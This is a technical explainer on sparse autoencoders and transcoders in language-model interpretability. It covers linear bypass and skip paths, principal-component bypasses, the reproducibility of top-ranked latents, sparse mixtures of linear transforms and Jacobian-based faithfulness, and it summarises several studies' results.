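Much of an autoencoder's reconstruction error is a linear function of the activation, and many dense latents work in pairs to represent a single direction that varies on almost every token. Both findings suggest giving the autoencoder a second, linear route from input to output. The reconstruction becomes

x̂ = Dz + Bx

plus the usual constant offset. Dz is the sum of the active latents' contributions, as before. B is a matrix that maps the activation directly to part of the reconstruction. This bypass path doesn't go through any latents, so L0 doesn't count it, and its effect on the features depends on how much freedom B has.

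### When the path copies the input

Without restrictions on B, the loss has a trivial minimum. Setting B to the identity matrix and every latent to zero gives x̂ = x for every activation. The squared error and any sparsity penalty are then zero, so no other solution can have a lower loss. The autoencoder would have learned no features, but the standard measurements would all look perfect. FVU and L0 would be 0, and replacing x with x̂ would not change the original model's loss.

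A TopK autoencoder has no sparsity penalty, but training still shrinks the latents' contribution towards zero, because once B copies the input, anything they add is an error.

The path can mislead well before it copies everything. In the first worked example, two latents with values of 3 and 2 reconstructed the activation (3, 1.6, 1.3) with a squared error of 0.25. If B multiplies the input by 0.9, the latents need to supply only the remaining tenth, (0.3, 0.16, 0.13). The same two latents, now with values of 0.3 and 0.2, leave an error of 0.0025. The error is 100 times smaller, but the latents explain the same share of their own target as before. With a penalty of 0.2 per active latent, switching both off now lowers the total loss, because it adds 0.13 to the error and removes 0.4 in penalties.

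A transcoder's skip connection can't collapse in this way, because its target is the MLP's output, and a copy of the input would usually be a poor prediction of that output. An autoencoder needs some other restriction, such as a limit on how many directions the bypass path can use.

### Limiting the path to a few directions

A rank-r path computes r weighted sums of the activation's coordinates, multiplies each sum by a direction, and adds the results:

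Bx = U(Vᵀx)

V and U each have r columns. The path's output always lies in the span of U's columns, which has at most r dimensions, so the path can't copy activations that vary in more than r dimensions.

Suppose the path works alone, on activations with a mean of zero. For a given r-dimensional space, the best it can do is output the point in that space closest to x. The average squared error is then the total variance minus the variance inside the space. The lowest error therefore comes from the space that holds the most variance, which is the one containing the top r principal components. If wᵢ is the share of variance along the i-th component,

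FVU = 1 − (w₁ + w₂ + … + wᵣ)

When one direction dominates the variance, a dense path can score very well without any features. In Delisle and Tan's Qwen-2.5-7B data, a rank-1 path alone would explain 99.9% of the variance. Outside PC1, though, a low-rank path is a poor substitute for a dictionary. In the nine models they tested, the next 64 principal components left 34–74% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained, compared with 12–32% for a standard autoencoder with 64 active latents.

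The top principal components may no longer be the best directions for the path to carry when it is paired with a dictionary. Suppose the activation has two perpendicular parts. One is a dense signal that is 1 on half of tokens and −1 on the other half. The other is a sparse feature with a value of 12 on 1% of tokens and zero elsewhere. Their variances are 1 and about 1.43, so a rank-1 path working alone would carry the sparse feature. The dictionary would then need two opposite latents for the dense signal, with exactly one active on each token, for an average L0 of 1. If the path carried the dense signal instead, the dictionary would need only one latent, active on 1% of tokens, for an average L0 of 0.01. Both arrangements reconstruct the activation exactly, so any penalty on active latents favours using the path for the dense signal.

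The path adds as many as r coefficients per token to the k active latents. With 64 active latents and a rank-24 path, the total is at most 88, or up to 38% more. These coefficients are harder to interpret than latents. They can be mixed together in any reversible way, and the mixing undone in U, without changing Bx, so only the space as a whole has a definite meaning.

By the description-length formula, a path coefficient takes fewer bits to send than an active latent. If a value takes 7 bits, a path coefficient takes only those 7, while an active latent in a dictionary of 65,536 takes up to 23 because the message must also identify the latent. Counting each path coefficient as one latent is therefore a strict test of whether the path merely adds capacity, but a generous test of how much a person can understand.

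### A learned path in Gemma 2 2B

In *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, Deng, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a low-rank path in parallel with BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders. They hypothesized that activations contain a low-rank, dense part that the model needs but sparse codes represent badly, and that this part is a major source of dense latents. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a rank-24 path reduced the number of dense latents by up to 84%. At matched sparsity, it also improved sparse probing and targeted probe perturbation (TPP) for both types of autoencoder.

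The fall in dense latents fits the retraining experiment by Sun and colleagues, in which deleting the space that dense latents covered kept most of them from forming. The fall shows that the path took over the dense signals, but it doesn't explain them. The sparse probing result is more credible than the TPP result, since Chanin's audit recommended against using TPP at all. But the sparse probing comparison still depends on what "matched sparsity" includes. If it includes only active latents, the autoencoder with the path had up to 24 extra coefficients per token, and 24 would be 16–48% more at an L0 between 50 and 150.

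The path had absorbed the top principal components and a few coordinates with unusually large values. Deng and colleagues then tested how much the model depends on them.

| Intervention | Cross-entropy multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Remove the path's component | 7.5 |
| Remove the top 24 principal components | 2.8 |
| Switch off the 787 sparse latents most aligned with the path | 2.9 |

Removing the path's component also cut accuracy on a topic classification task from 98.7% to chance. The task used MMLU, a collection of exam questions on academic and professional subjects. Switching off 2,048 topic-related latents left accuracy almost unchanged.

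Lost information alone can't explain a 7.5-fold increase in cross-entropy. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so a model that assigned every token equal probability would have a cross-entropy of about 12.5 nats. Removing the path made the model worse than that unless its original cross-entropy was below 1.7 nats. Delisle and Tan measured about 3 nats for Gemma-2-2B on encyclopedia text, and 7.5 times that is 22.5. A model that does so much worse than uniform guessing is making confident wrong predictions, probably because the altered activation is unlike anything its later layers normally receive.

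This may also help explain why removing the top 24 principal components did much less damage, although the two spaces were nearly identical. A learned path doesn't have to output exactly the part of the activation that lies in its space. Suppose an activation has a value of 100 in one direction, and the path outputs 110 while the latents contribute −10, which gives the correct total. Subtracting the path's output from the activation leaves −10, whereas removing the direction leaves zero. Where coordinates are very large, a mismatch that is small in relative terms can still be a large change.

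There are two ways to read these results. Deng and colleagues interpret the path as holding a compact part of the activation that a dictionary can represent only by spreading the same information over many latents. The topic result supports this. If switching off thousands of topic latents doesn't affect classification, the information must be available elsewhere, and a person would struggle to find all of it by reading latents.

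The less favourable reading is that the dense path captures information that the features ought to explain. Position in a sentence might reasonably go to a dense path, but people hope to find the topic of a text in the dictionary. If 24 uninterpreted coefficients now carry most of the information about topic, someone who reads only the latents could miss it. A monitor for a dangerous subject, for example, might need to check the path as well as the features.

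The improvement in sparse probing counts against the strongest version of this objection, since at least some labelled concepts became easier to detect from a few latents. But it doesn't show whether the objection holds for topic. A direct test would retrain a topic classifier on only the latents of the dictionary trained with the path, and compare it with the same classifier on the path's 24 coefficients. Both readings could be right if topic is a dense signal that sparse codes represent badly and the path represents it in a form nobody has yet interpreted.

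### Why TopK rebuilds PC1 differently each time

Delisle and Tan used a much smaller path with only one direction, PC1, which they chose before training. They did this to address a reproducibility problem. They ranked latents by how much the model's loss rose when each was set to zero, then looked for matches to the top 50 in dictionaries trained from different random seeds, counting decoder directions with a cosine of at least 0.7 as a match. In five models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 had no match, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

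The latents responsible are mostly those that help reconstruct PC1. As the two-latent example showed, many different groups of partly cancelling latents can reproduce a single direction exactly. TopK doesn't penalise large values or, within its budget of 64, the use of several latents where one would do, so each training run ends up with a different group.

Delisle and Tan call the members of these groups tiles and identify them by the squared cosine between each decoder direction and PC1. Tiles typically begin at a squared cosine between 0.01 and 0.03, an angle of 80 to 84 degrees, so many are nearly perpendicular to the direction they help to build. Each dictionary had 38 to 106 tiles, about 1% of its live latents, and at most 2.6% of them recurred in another run. Five of the ten dictionaries had no latent that pointed closely along PC1.

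Tiles reach the top of the ranking because switching one off breaks the cancellation. To test this, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top-50 latent's contribution that was perpendicular to PC1. This left the reconstruction of PC1 intact, yet in GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and two Pythia models it raised the loss by 88–100% as much as removing the whole latent did. They also measured the cancellation directly in a broader group of latents that point partly along PC1. In Qwen, the squared lengths of the perpendicular contributions added up to 457 times the squared length of their sum. For randomly chosen groups, the ratio was about 1.

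This is a problem for anyone who uses ablation to find important features. If removing a latent badly damages the model, a researcher might conclude that the latent represents something important, even though another training run would never have produced it.

### Taking PC1 out and putting it back

The bypass first computes v, the direction of PC1, from training data. It then splits each activation, after subtracting the mean, into a part along v and the rest. The autoencoder sees and learns to reproduce only the rest. At inference, the removed part goes back in:

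x̂ = mean + SAE(rest) + (v · (x − mean)) v

The matrix B is therefore vvᵀ, a fixed rank-1 projection. It can't absorb anything further during training, unlike a learned path.

The table gives the effect on six models. "Matched" is the share of the top 50 latents that have a match in another run. Every autoencoder has up to 64 active latents, and the bypass adds one coefficient.

| Model | Matched, standard | Matched, bypass | Error outside PC1, standard | Error outside PC1, bypass | Splice cost, standard | Splice cost, bypass |
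|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.5% | 73% | 14.1% | 13.7% | 0.081 | 0.074 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4% | 95.5% | 28.4% | 27.8% | 0.238 | 0.213 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5% | 94.5% | 25.5% | 24.3% | 0.089 | 0.086 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6% | 99.5% | 33.0% | 21.8% | 0.115 | 0.065 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 87% | 93.5% | 20.8% | 20.6% | 0.089 | 0.084 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 92% | 94.5% | 21.7% | 21.5% | 0.080 | 0.078 |

Agreement improves greatly wherever it was poor, but reconstruction improves substantially only in Qwen. In the other models, the error outside PC1 falls by 1–5% of its previous value. Part of the improvement comes from freeing latents that had been used for directions partly aligned with PC1. On tokens with massive activations, standard autoencoders for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen used about 63 of their 64 active latents this way. On ordinary tokens, those for Qwen still used about 27 this way, compared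 with one to three for the other two models, which may be why Qwen gains so much.

The bypass improves the dictionary as a whole less than the agreement figures suggest. In GPT-2, 46.6% of all live latents had a match without the bypass and 44.3% with it. In Qwen, the share rose from 47.8% to 61.4%, but in most models it changed by only a few percentage points. The bypass mainly stops about 1% of the dictionary from dominating the ranking.

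A single direction is enough for that. On Pythia-160M, removing PC1 raised agreement among the top 50 from 4% to 86%, and removing between 2 and 50 components gave 74–90%. The bypass is unnecessary where no direction dominates. At the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where PC1 holds only 11% of the variance, agreement was 96% without the bypass and 92% with it.

Interpretability scores follow a similar pattern. Delisle and Tan ran an automated interpretability test on eight models, first with Qwen2.5-32B describing the latents and Mistral Small judging the descriptions, then with the roles reversed. The score is the probability that the judge gives a higher rating to a passage where the latent fires than to one where it doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5. Each cell shows the score without the bypass, then with it.

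| Model | Top 100 latents, Qwen explains | Top 100 latents, Mistral explains | Random 100 latents, Qwen explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.470, 0.727 | 0.665, 0.715 | 0.753, 0.757 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.551, 0.732 | 0.669, 0.743 | 0.773, 0.755 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.521, 0.722 | 0.586, 0.699 | 0.789, 0.818 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.835, 0.742 | 0.831, 0.733 | 0.819, 0.805 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.800, 0.760 | 0.789, 0.751 | 0.832, 0.806 |

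In GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen, the top latents became much easier to describe because tiles no longer made up most of the ranking. Random latents were about as easy to describe as before, so there is no sign that the bypass makes features in general more interpretable. In Llama, the top latents became clearly harder to describe. The size of the gain also depends heavily on which model writes the descriptions. When Mistral wrote them and the inactive passages came from places where a similar latent fired, the gains in GPT-2 and Qwen disappeared.

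### Getting similar agreement without a bypass

If the tiling occurs because TopK doesn't penalise large values, adding a penalty on them should prevent it. When several latents reconstruct an activation exactly, their values must add up to at least the activation's length, with equality only if every active direction points along the activation. In the earlier two-latent example, the cancelling pair used two values of 2.88, totalling 5.76, to produce a vector of length one. An aligned latent would need a value of 1, so it would incur a smaller L1 penalty.

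Adding such a penalty to the TopK loss on GPT-2 raised agreement among the top 50 from 6.4% to 94.9%, while L0 changed only from 64.0 to 63.5 and error outside PC1 from 13.94% to 13.87%. Autoencoders trained with a ReLU and an L1 penalty had 95–100% agreement in every model without a bypass. Later designs dropped the L1 penalty because it shrinks latents, but it evidently also keeps agreement high.

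This explanation is incomplete. The number of GPT-2 latents at intermediate angles to PC1 rose from 65 to about 1,300, whereas the simple argument predicts that PC1 will end up on one aligned latent. However, 72% of these intermediate latents now recurred across runs. The right penalty strength can also be hard to find. In a separate set of GPT-2 runs with clipped gradients, a penalty of the same nominal size switched off almost all latents, leaving an average of 0.05 active per token. Those autoencoders still explained about 95% of the total variance, because about 95% of it lay along PC1.

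A researcher could also initialize one latent along PC1 and then train as usual. This cut the median number of tiles in GPT-2 from 65 to one and raised agreement from 5.5% to 68%, but it increased error outside PC1 from 14.9% to 16.5%.

For an existing dictionary, the simplest remedy is to exclude from the ranking any latent whose squared cosine with PC1 exceeds a cutoff. Delisle and Tan's cutoff of 0.01 excluded 0.7–3.9% of live latents. Agreement among the 50 most important remaining latents was 77.5–96%, about the same as with the bypass. This method improves the choice of features but not fidelity, because the reconstruction doesn't change.

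It also worked about as well for choosing latents to edit. Delisle and Tan tried to make a model switch between "is" and "are" by copying the values of five of the top 50 latents from a sentence with a different subject. They counted an edit as successful only if it changed the model's preferred verb and copying the values from a sentence that differed in some other noun did not.

| Model | Standard ranking | PC1-aligned latents excluded | Bypass |
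|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0% | 9.0% | 7.1% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0% | 31.9% | 37.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0% | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.1% |

Some of the instability comes from the ranking method. When Delisle and Tan left the first token of each text out of the ranking loss, agreement for standard GPT-2 autoencoders rose from 5.5% to 70%. It reached 83% when they replaced each latent's nonzero values with other values it normally takes, instead of setting them to zero. In Pythia-1.4B, the same replacement gave 27.5% agreement without the bypass and 95.5% with it. The bypass is the more dependable fix, but anyone who only needs a better list of features can often change the ranking method instead of retraining.

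### Finding out what a path carries

A lower error may come from either the features or the path. Both studies removed the path's contribution and measured how much the model's predictions worsened, but a model can depend on a signal that carries almost no information about the text. To distinguish dependence from information, Delisle and Tan replace PC1's coefficient in the original activation with either its overall mean or its mean at the same position in the text. The table gives the model's cross-entropy in nats.

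| Model | Unchanged | PC1 at overall mean | PC1 at mean for position | Random direction at mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.929 | 4.728 | 3.933 | 3.938 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.600 | 4.610 | 2.600 | 2.599 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.578 | 8.443 | 4.437 | 2.585 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.004 | 3.188 | 3.007 | 3.005 |

Setting PC1 to the same value at every position makes Llama's predictions much worse, but using the typical value for each position restores them completely. Llama therefore depends on PC1, but only for positional information in these predictions. In Qwen, typical values for each position restore the predictions only partly, as expected for a model whose massive activations also occur beyond the first token. A rank-24 path should be tested in the same way, because a 7.5-fold increase in cross-entropy shows only that the model depends on the path.

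The path can also be tested without the latents. PC1 alone explains nearly all the variance in GPT-2 and Qwen, so a low total FVU there is no evidence for the features. A fuller test, which Delisle and Tan don't report, would splice only the path's output into the model and measure the loss. If the path alone preserved most of the predictions, a small increase in loss from splicing in the whole autoencoder would be weak evidence for its features.

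Probes can show what kind of information the path contains. Delisle and Tan trained classifiers for sentiment, emotion and news topic on four datasets. Classifiers using only PC1 averaged 38–40% accuracy, compared with about 35% for uniform guessing. Removing PC1 from the full activation changed accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. With 20 latents, the average accuracy of standard and bypass dictionaries differed by less than one percentage point in every model, and adding the PC1 coefficient to the bypass latents made little difference.

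These tasks might not need the information in PC1. In GPT-2, a linear regression on the full activation explained 98.8% of the variance in the logarithm of a token's position, compared with 82.6% without PC1. In Gemma-2-9B, the figure fell from 97% to 68%. Probing a bypass path can rule out only the properties tested, so someone who plans to study position should be more cautious about bypassing PC1 than someone studying sentiment.

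Deng and colleagues tested their path for topic information indirectly, by removing the path. The classifier in such a test needs to be retrained on the altered activations, since a shift in inputs alone could reduce a classifier trained on intact activations to chance accuracy. If the classifier uses the model's later layers or its answers, an intervention that ruins the model's predictions would probably ruin topic classification too, wherever the topic information was. Training a classifier on the path's coefficients alone avoids both problems.

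Delisle and Tan retrained the bypass with 63 latents, for a total of 64 with PC1, to check whether extra coefficients explain the improvement. The table shows error outside PC1.

| Model | 64 latents | 63 latents and PC1 | 64 latents and PC1 | Share of improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 14.1% | 13.8% | 13.7% | 75% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 22.6% | 22.4% | 22.3% | 80% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20.8% | 20.7% | 20.6% | 68% |
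| Qwen-2.5-7B | 32.3% | 20.2% | 20.1% | 99% |

Most of the improvement remains, but it was small to start with in three of the models. The benefit to predictions is less certain in GPT-2. In a separate test with three seeds, the spliced model's cross-entropy was 4.114 with the standard autoencoder and 4.116 with the bypass at a matched budget. In Qwen, cross-entropy fell from 2.505 to 2.465 with the bypass. Matching the budget matters much more for a rank-24 path than for a rank-1 path, and the fairest comparison would reduce the number of active latents by 24.

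The last comparison replaces PC1 with random directions. In the vision model DINOv2-base, bypassing PC1 lowered error outside PC1 from 34.3% to 33.3%, while bypassing a random direction left it at 34.4%. Delisle and Tan also ran this comparison on crosscoders, which use one sparse code to reconstruct two sets of activations at once. On four pairs of activation sets from Pythia-1.4B, bypassing PC1 in both inputs raised agreement among the top 50 from 3–4% to 83–93%. With random directions, agreement was only 1–3%. The benefit therefore comes from PC1 in particular, not merely from having an extra coefficient.

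Random directions can be a misleading control when one direction holds most of the variance, because nearly all of them overlap slightly with it. On average, PC1's share of the variance along a random direction equals its share of the total, which is 97% in GPT-2. The coefficient along a random direction is therefore largely a scaled copy of the PC1 coefficient. Some random directions in GPT-2 predicted a token's position better than PC1 did, but random directions did much worse when Delisle and Tan made them perpendicular to PC1. Deng and colleagues' comparison with the top 24 principal components is more demanding than one with random directions, because those components hold more variance than any other 24 directions.

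## Skip connections in transcoders

A transcoder with a skip connection still needs its latents, because no linear map of an MLP layer's input fully predicts the layer's output. An autoencoder with an unrestricted linear path would not need latents, since that path could copy the input directly to the output.

A linear map can still predict a lot of it. Suppose an MLP neuron computes ReLU(x), and x follows a standard normal distribution. Since

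ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2

the best linear prediction is x/2 plus a constant, which explains 73% of the neuron's variance. The rest, |x|/2, is uncorrelated with x, so the latents have to supply it. If the neuron computed |x| instead, a linear map would explain nothing.

A skip transcoder's fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) depends on the choice of target. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) introduced the skip transcoder in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* and point out that adding the identity matrix to its skip connection turns it into a model of the residual stream. This would not change the latents or the increase in the language model's loss when the transcoder is spliced in. But if the MLP's output had a tenth of the stream's variance, an FVU of 0.2 on the output would become 0.02 on the stream.

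### The equation and the rank argument

Paulo and colleagues' skip transcoder computes

f(x) = W₂ TopK(W₁x + b₁) + W_skip x + b₂

W₁ is the encoder, W₂ is the decoder and W_skip is the skip connection. Training starts with W₂ and W_skip at zero and b₂ at the MLP's mean output, so the transcoder at first predicts that mean for every token. The loss is only the squared error, which doesn't specify which part of the output should come from the latents and which from the skip connection.

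Their case for adding W_skip concerns the rank of a linear map, which is the number of independent directions its output can take. A ReLU layer divides its inputs into regions. Within a region the same neurons are active, and the layer acts as a single linear map plus a constant. In a model with 768 dimensions, that map can have a rank of several hundred. A transcoder is also linear as long as the same k latents stay active, and its map is

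J = d₁e₁ᵀ + d₂e₂ᵀ + … + d_k e_kᵀ

where e is a latent's encoder direction and d its decoder direction. Each term has rank one, so J has rank at most k. A skip connection adds W_skip to the sum, which removes the limit. J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that describes how the output responds to small changes in the input. The argument also works for smoother nonlinearities than ReLU, whose Jacobians change gradually.

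The rank limit applies only to how the output changes with the input. One active latent can reproduce any single output vector exactly, so a low rank doesn't force a high reconstruction error if the dictionary is large enough. The skip connection adds the same matrix to the transcoder's Jacobian for every input, so it should help most when the MLP's Jacobians share a high-rank part and differ from one another in ways that a few latents can describe. Paulo and colleagues believe the skip connection means the latents don't have to reproduce this shared part, but they didn't test that explanation.

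### Separating the two gains

On Pythia-160M, Paulo and colleagues compared a TopK autoencoder trained on MLP outputs, a plain transcoder and a skip transcoder. They trained each on 8 billion tokens. On larger models they compared only the autoencoder and the skip transcoder. Llama 3.1 70B wrote explanations for about 500 latents per model, then tested each explanation on 50 passages where the latent fired and 50 where it didn't. The loss increase is the percentage rise in the language model's loss when the autoencoder's or transcoder's output replaces the MLP's.

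| Model | Active latents | Fuzzing: autoencoder | Fuzzing: transcoder | Fuzzing: skip | Loss increase: autoencoder | Loss increase: transcoder | Loss increase: skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32 | 74.6 | 85.4 | 86.4 | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | 71.8 | 83.7 | 86.9 | 0.79% | 1.46% | 0.59% |
| Pythia-410M | 32 | 78.4 | – | 89.5 | 0.49% | – | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 77.2 | – | 85.7 | 1.50% | – | 1.00% |
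| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 80.5 | – | 84.6 | 1.60% | – | 0.53% |

On Pythia-160M with 32 active latents, most of the gain in interpretability came from switching from an autoencoder to a transcoder, which raised the fuzzing score by 10.8 points and the detection score by 8.5. Adding a skip connection raised them by another 1 and 2.2 points, respectively. The gain in fidelity came entirely from the skip connection, because the plain transcoder increased the loss slightly more than the autoencoder did, and adding the skip connection cut that increase by about 40%.

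The skip's effect looks even larger with 64 active latents, but that comparison is less reliable because the plain transcoder's training may have gone badly. It did more damage with 64 active latents than with 32, although extra latents should help. For the three larger models, the table doesn't separate the effect of the skip from that of transcoding.

Extra parameters can't explain the skip connection's benefit, because on Pythia-160M it adds only about 590,000 weights to the roughly 50 million in the encoder and decoder. But its output can vary in up to 768 directions, and a matched-budget comparison would require removing 768 active latents to compensate. This is impossible because the code has only 32.

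Paulo and colleagues say the skip does not reduce interpretability, but they scored only the latents. If the skip computes the part of the layer's output that is hardest to describe, the latents' average score could rise without the layer as a whole becoming easier to understand. There is little sign of this, since scores rose only slightly and skip transcoders and autoencoders had similar results on sparse probing and absorption. But none of these tests measures what the skip computes.

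Plain transcoders reconstruct worse than autoencoders in some studies but not in others. Dunefsky and colleagues found that transcoders did as well or better on GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, though the learning rate was tuned on transcoders and then reused for the autoencoders. Shi and colleagues contrast this with Gemma Scope, where transcoders did worse than MLP-output autoencoders at all six layers tested in Gemma 2 2B.

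The size of the interpretability gain is also uncertain. In a blind test on Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 of 50 transcoder latents interpretable, compared with 38 of 50 autoencoder latents. Six of those transcoder latents and 16 of the autoencoder latents fired on only one token. However, the autoencoder in that test reproduced the MLP's input, while the one in Paulo and colleagues' test reproduced the MLP's output.

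### What an affine-only baseline would add

Paulo and colleagues leave to future work what W_skip contains and how the full skip transcoder compares with an affine approximation of the MLP (a linear map plus a constant). *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025) uses a skip transcoder for the MLP in the sixth layer of Pythia-160M and also postpones the analysis. The omission matters more there because written explanations can replace only the latents, so the skip remains a matrix of numbers.

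An affine-only baseline would show how much the latents contribute. Suppose that splicing in the MLP's mean output raised the loss by 4%, the best affine map raised it by 1.5%, and the skip transcoder raised it by 0.73%. The affine map alone would achieve about three-quarters of the skip transcoder's improvement over the mean. Dunefsky and colleagues plot the mean output as a worst case, but an affine map is a harder baseline to beat. Researchers would need to train that map separately. Switching off the latents of a trained skip transcoder isn't equivalent, because the latents and the skip may have learned to cancel parts of each other.

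Later work only partly supports the skip. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) adopts the design because of Paulo and colleagues' results. When Shabalin and Piotrowski added a skip to MLPs pruned to their most active neurons, reconstruction error fell in every model they tried, but the predictions for Gemma 3 4B didn't improve. The linear correction already in place may have left little for the skip to improve, so this finding doesn't contradict the Pythia result.

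### Tracing influence through a matrix

The main objection to a skip connection is that it leaves part of the computation dense and unexplained. Defenders can reply that a linear map is easy to trace. Dunefsky and colleagues showed that, without attention in between, an earlier latent contributes

z × (d · e′)

to the score of a later one. Here z is the earlier latent's value, d its decoder direction and e′ the later latent's encoder direction. Only z depends on the text, so the product d · e′ describes the connection for every input, provided the normalisation factors stay fixed.

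Now suppose there is an MLP layer between the two latents, and its skip matrix is W. The earlier latent's contribution, leaving out any effect through the middle layer's latents, becomes

z × (d + Wd) · e′

If d is (1, 0), e′ is (0, 1), and W turns (1, 0) into (0, 0.5), then the direct connection is zero and the connection through the skip is 0.5z. The value 0.5z is exact, and W is the same for every input.

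Knowing the exact weight of a connection between two latents does not explain the connection. The transformer's own residual connection leaves a direction unchanged, so someone who understands the earlier latent knows what reaches the later one. But the transcoder's skip matrix W can turn one direction into another, such as "France" into "Paris", without any latent representing that step. The graph would show that "France" contributed to a later "Paris" latent, but not how.

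Whether this is a loss depends on what the skip replaces. An error node has no incoming edges, so moving part of the error into the skip lets a researcher trace influence further back, but moving computation from interpretable latents into the skip makes the explanation worse. Paulo and colleagues expect skip transcoders to help circuit analysis because of their lower error, but they ran no circuit experiments.

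They suggest studying W_skip with a singular value decomposition, which writes it as a sum of rank-one pieces. Each piece maps one input direction to one output direction. If a few large pieces accounted for most of the matrix, someone could examine them one by one, but if hundreds were of similar size, this would be little easier than reading the matrix itself.

### Linear maps that switch on and off

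A skip connection applies one linear map to every token. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, use many maps, with only a few active at a time. Their replacement for an MLP layer, called a MOLT, computes

f(x) = sum over t of φ(e_t · x − b_t) × U_t V_t x

The first factor is a gate that sets whether transform t is active and how strongly. U_t V_t is a low-rank matrix. The sparsity penalty multiplies each gate's value by the size of its matrix, much as some transcoder penalties multiply a latent's value by the length of its decoder direction.

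A transcoder latent always writes the same direction, whereas a transform's output depends on its input. A transcoder might need one latent per country to map countries to their capitals. A single transform could be active whenever the text requires a capital city, and map the direction for France to the one for Paris and the direction for Japan to the one for Tokyo. Lindsey and colleagues developed the method partly because their transcoders had represented addition as a huge lookup table, with latents for individual facts such as 6 + 9 ending in 5.

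In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the best results came from a mixture of ranks, with two transforms of rank 256, four of rank 128, eight of rank 64 and sixteen of rank 32 for every one of rank 512. With the same number of parameters and the same L0, MOLTs had much lower reconstruction error than transcoders. The smallest MOLTs beat transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much compute, though Lindsey and colleagues caution that the largest transcoders may have been poorly tuned.

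L0 understates the complexity of a MOLT. A rank-512 transform counts as one active unit, although its output can vary in 512 directions. The 31 transforms in the basic set have an average rank of 83, so ten active ones could write to about 830 directions, while ten transcoder latents write to ten. Comparing MOLTs and transcoders with equal numbers of parameters is a fair test of efficiency, but equal L0 doesn't mean that they are equally easy to understand.

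Lindsey and colleagues found that describing when a transform is active was about as easy as describing when a transcoder latent is active. One high-rank transform is active on full stops and another on Spanish text. They found it harder to interpret what a transform does to its input. Some transforms performed recognisable computations in attribution graphs, but many connections ran through transforms that were active on words such as "is". In one case, a "France" feature led to a "Paris" feature through a "France" transform, and the transform added little to the explanation.

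A related design, the mixture of decoders by Oldfield and colleagues, uses full-rank transforms. To limit the number of parameters, all the transforms share one output matrix, and each transform rescales the matrix's rows differently. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that separate low-rank transforms will have more narrowly defined functions, but they haven't compared the two designs.

### Comparing responses to small changes

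A replacement can match an MLP's outputs and still respond wrongly when its input changes. To test for this, Lindsey and colleagues compute the cosine similarity between the flattened Jacobians of the MLP and its replacement at each token, then average over tokens. On an 18-layer model, MOLTs scored substantially higher than transcoders at the same L0. Wider transcoders scored lower, while MOLTs' scores changed less with size.

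The rank limit is one reason transcoder scores are low. If an MLP responded equally strongly in n independent directions, the best rank-k match to its Jacobian would have a cosine of √(k/n), which is 0.20 for 32 active latents and 768 dimensions. Real MLPs respond more strongly in some directions than in others, so the actual maximum is higher. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured about 0.3 for a Gemma 3 4B transcoder with an average of 47 active latents and 2,560 dimensions, where the formula gives 0.14. Their score indicates a considerable mismatch, but it can't be used to determine how much better a transcoder of the same sparsity could do.

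A skip connection could raise the maximum fidelity of a transcoder by supplying the average Jacobian, which the latents would then adjust for each token. Paulo and colleagues didn't report testing this in their skip transcoders, so the main theoretical argument for the skip connection remains unchecked.

### A transcoder that memorises

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives a simple case in which a transcoder gets the right answer by the wrong method. The original layer takes the absolute value of each coordinate, which two ReLU neurons can do:

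|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

When the coordinates vary independently, a transcoder learns essentially this solution. Olah then repeats one input, p, in which the first three coordinates are 1 and the rest are 0. The correct solution needs three active latents for p, one per coordinate. The transcoder can save two of them by learning a latent for the whole input, such as

p × ReLU(p · x − 2)

The table shows what happens to the first three coordinates when only this latent is active.

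| Input | Correct output | Output of the memorising latent |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1.1, 1, 1) | (1.1, 1, 1) | (1.1, 1.1, 1.1) |
| (−1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |

The latent's output is exact on the repeated input but wrong on nearby inputs, because raising one coordinate raises all three outputs. At p, the correct Jacobian is the identity matrix on these coordinates, while the latent's is a matrix of ones. The cosine similarity between them is 0.58.

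Such latents appear only when the data repeat an input and training rewards sparsity. When p made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned a memorising latent, and its ordinary latents for the first three coordinates stopped firing on p. This resembles absorption in an autoencoder but is worse, because absorption gives an awkward description of a real activation, while a memorising latent describes a computation that the original layer doesn't perform.

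Olah's proposed remedy adds the squared difference between the two Jacobians to the loss. Computing full Jacobians would be too expensive, so he multiplies each one by a random vector v and penalises

‖J_MLP v − J_transcoder v‖²

which on average is proportional to the full difference. This removed the memorising latent, although some of the ordinary latents still pointed in slightly wrong directions.

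A transcoder could also lower this penalty in an unintended way. At x = 1, a latent computing ReLU(100x − 99.9) has a value of only 0.1 but a slope of 100, so it could correct the Jacobian while adding little to an L1 penalty. A penalty closer to a count of active latents discourages this.

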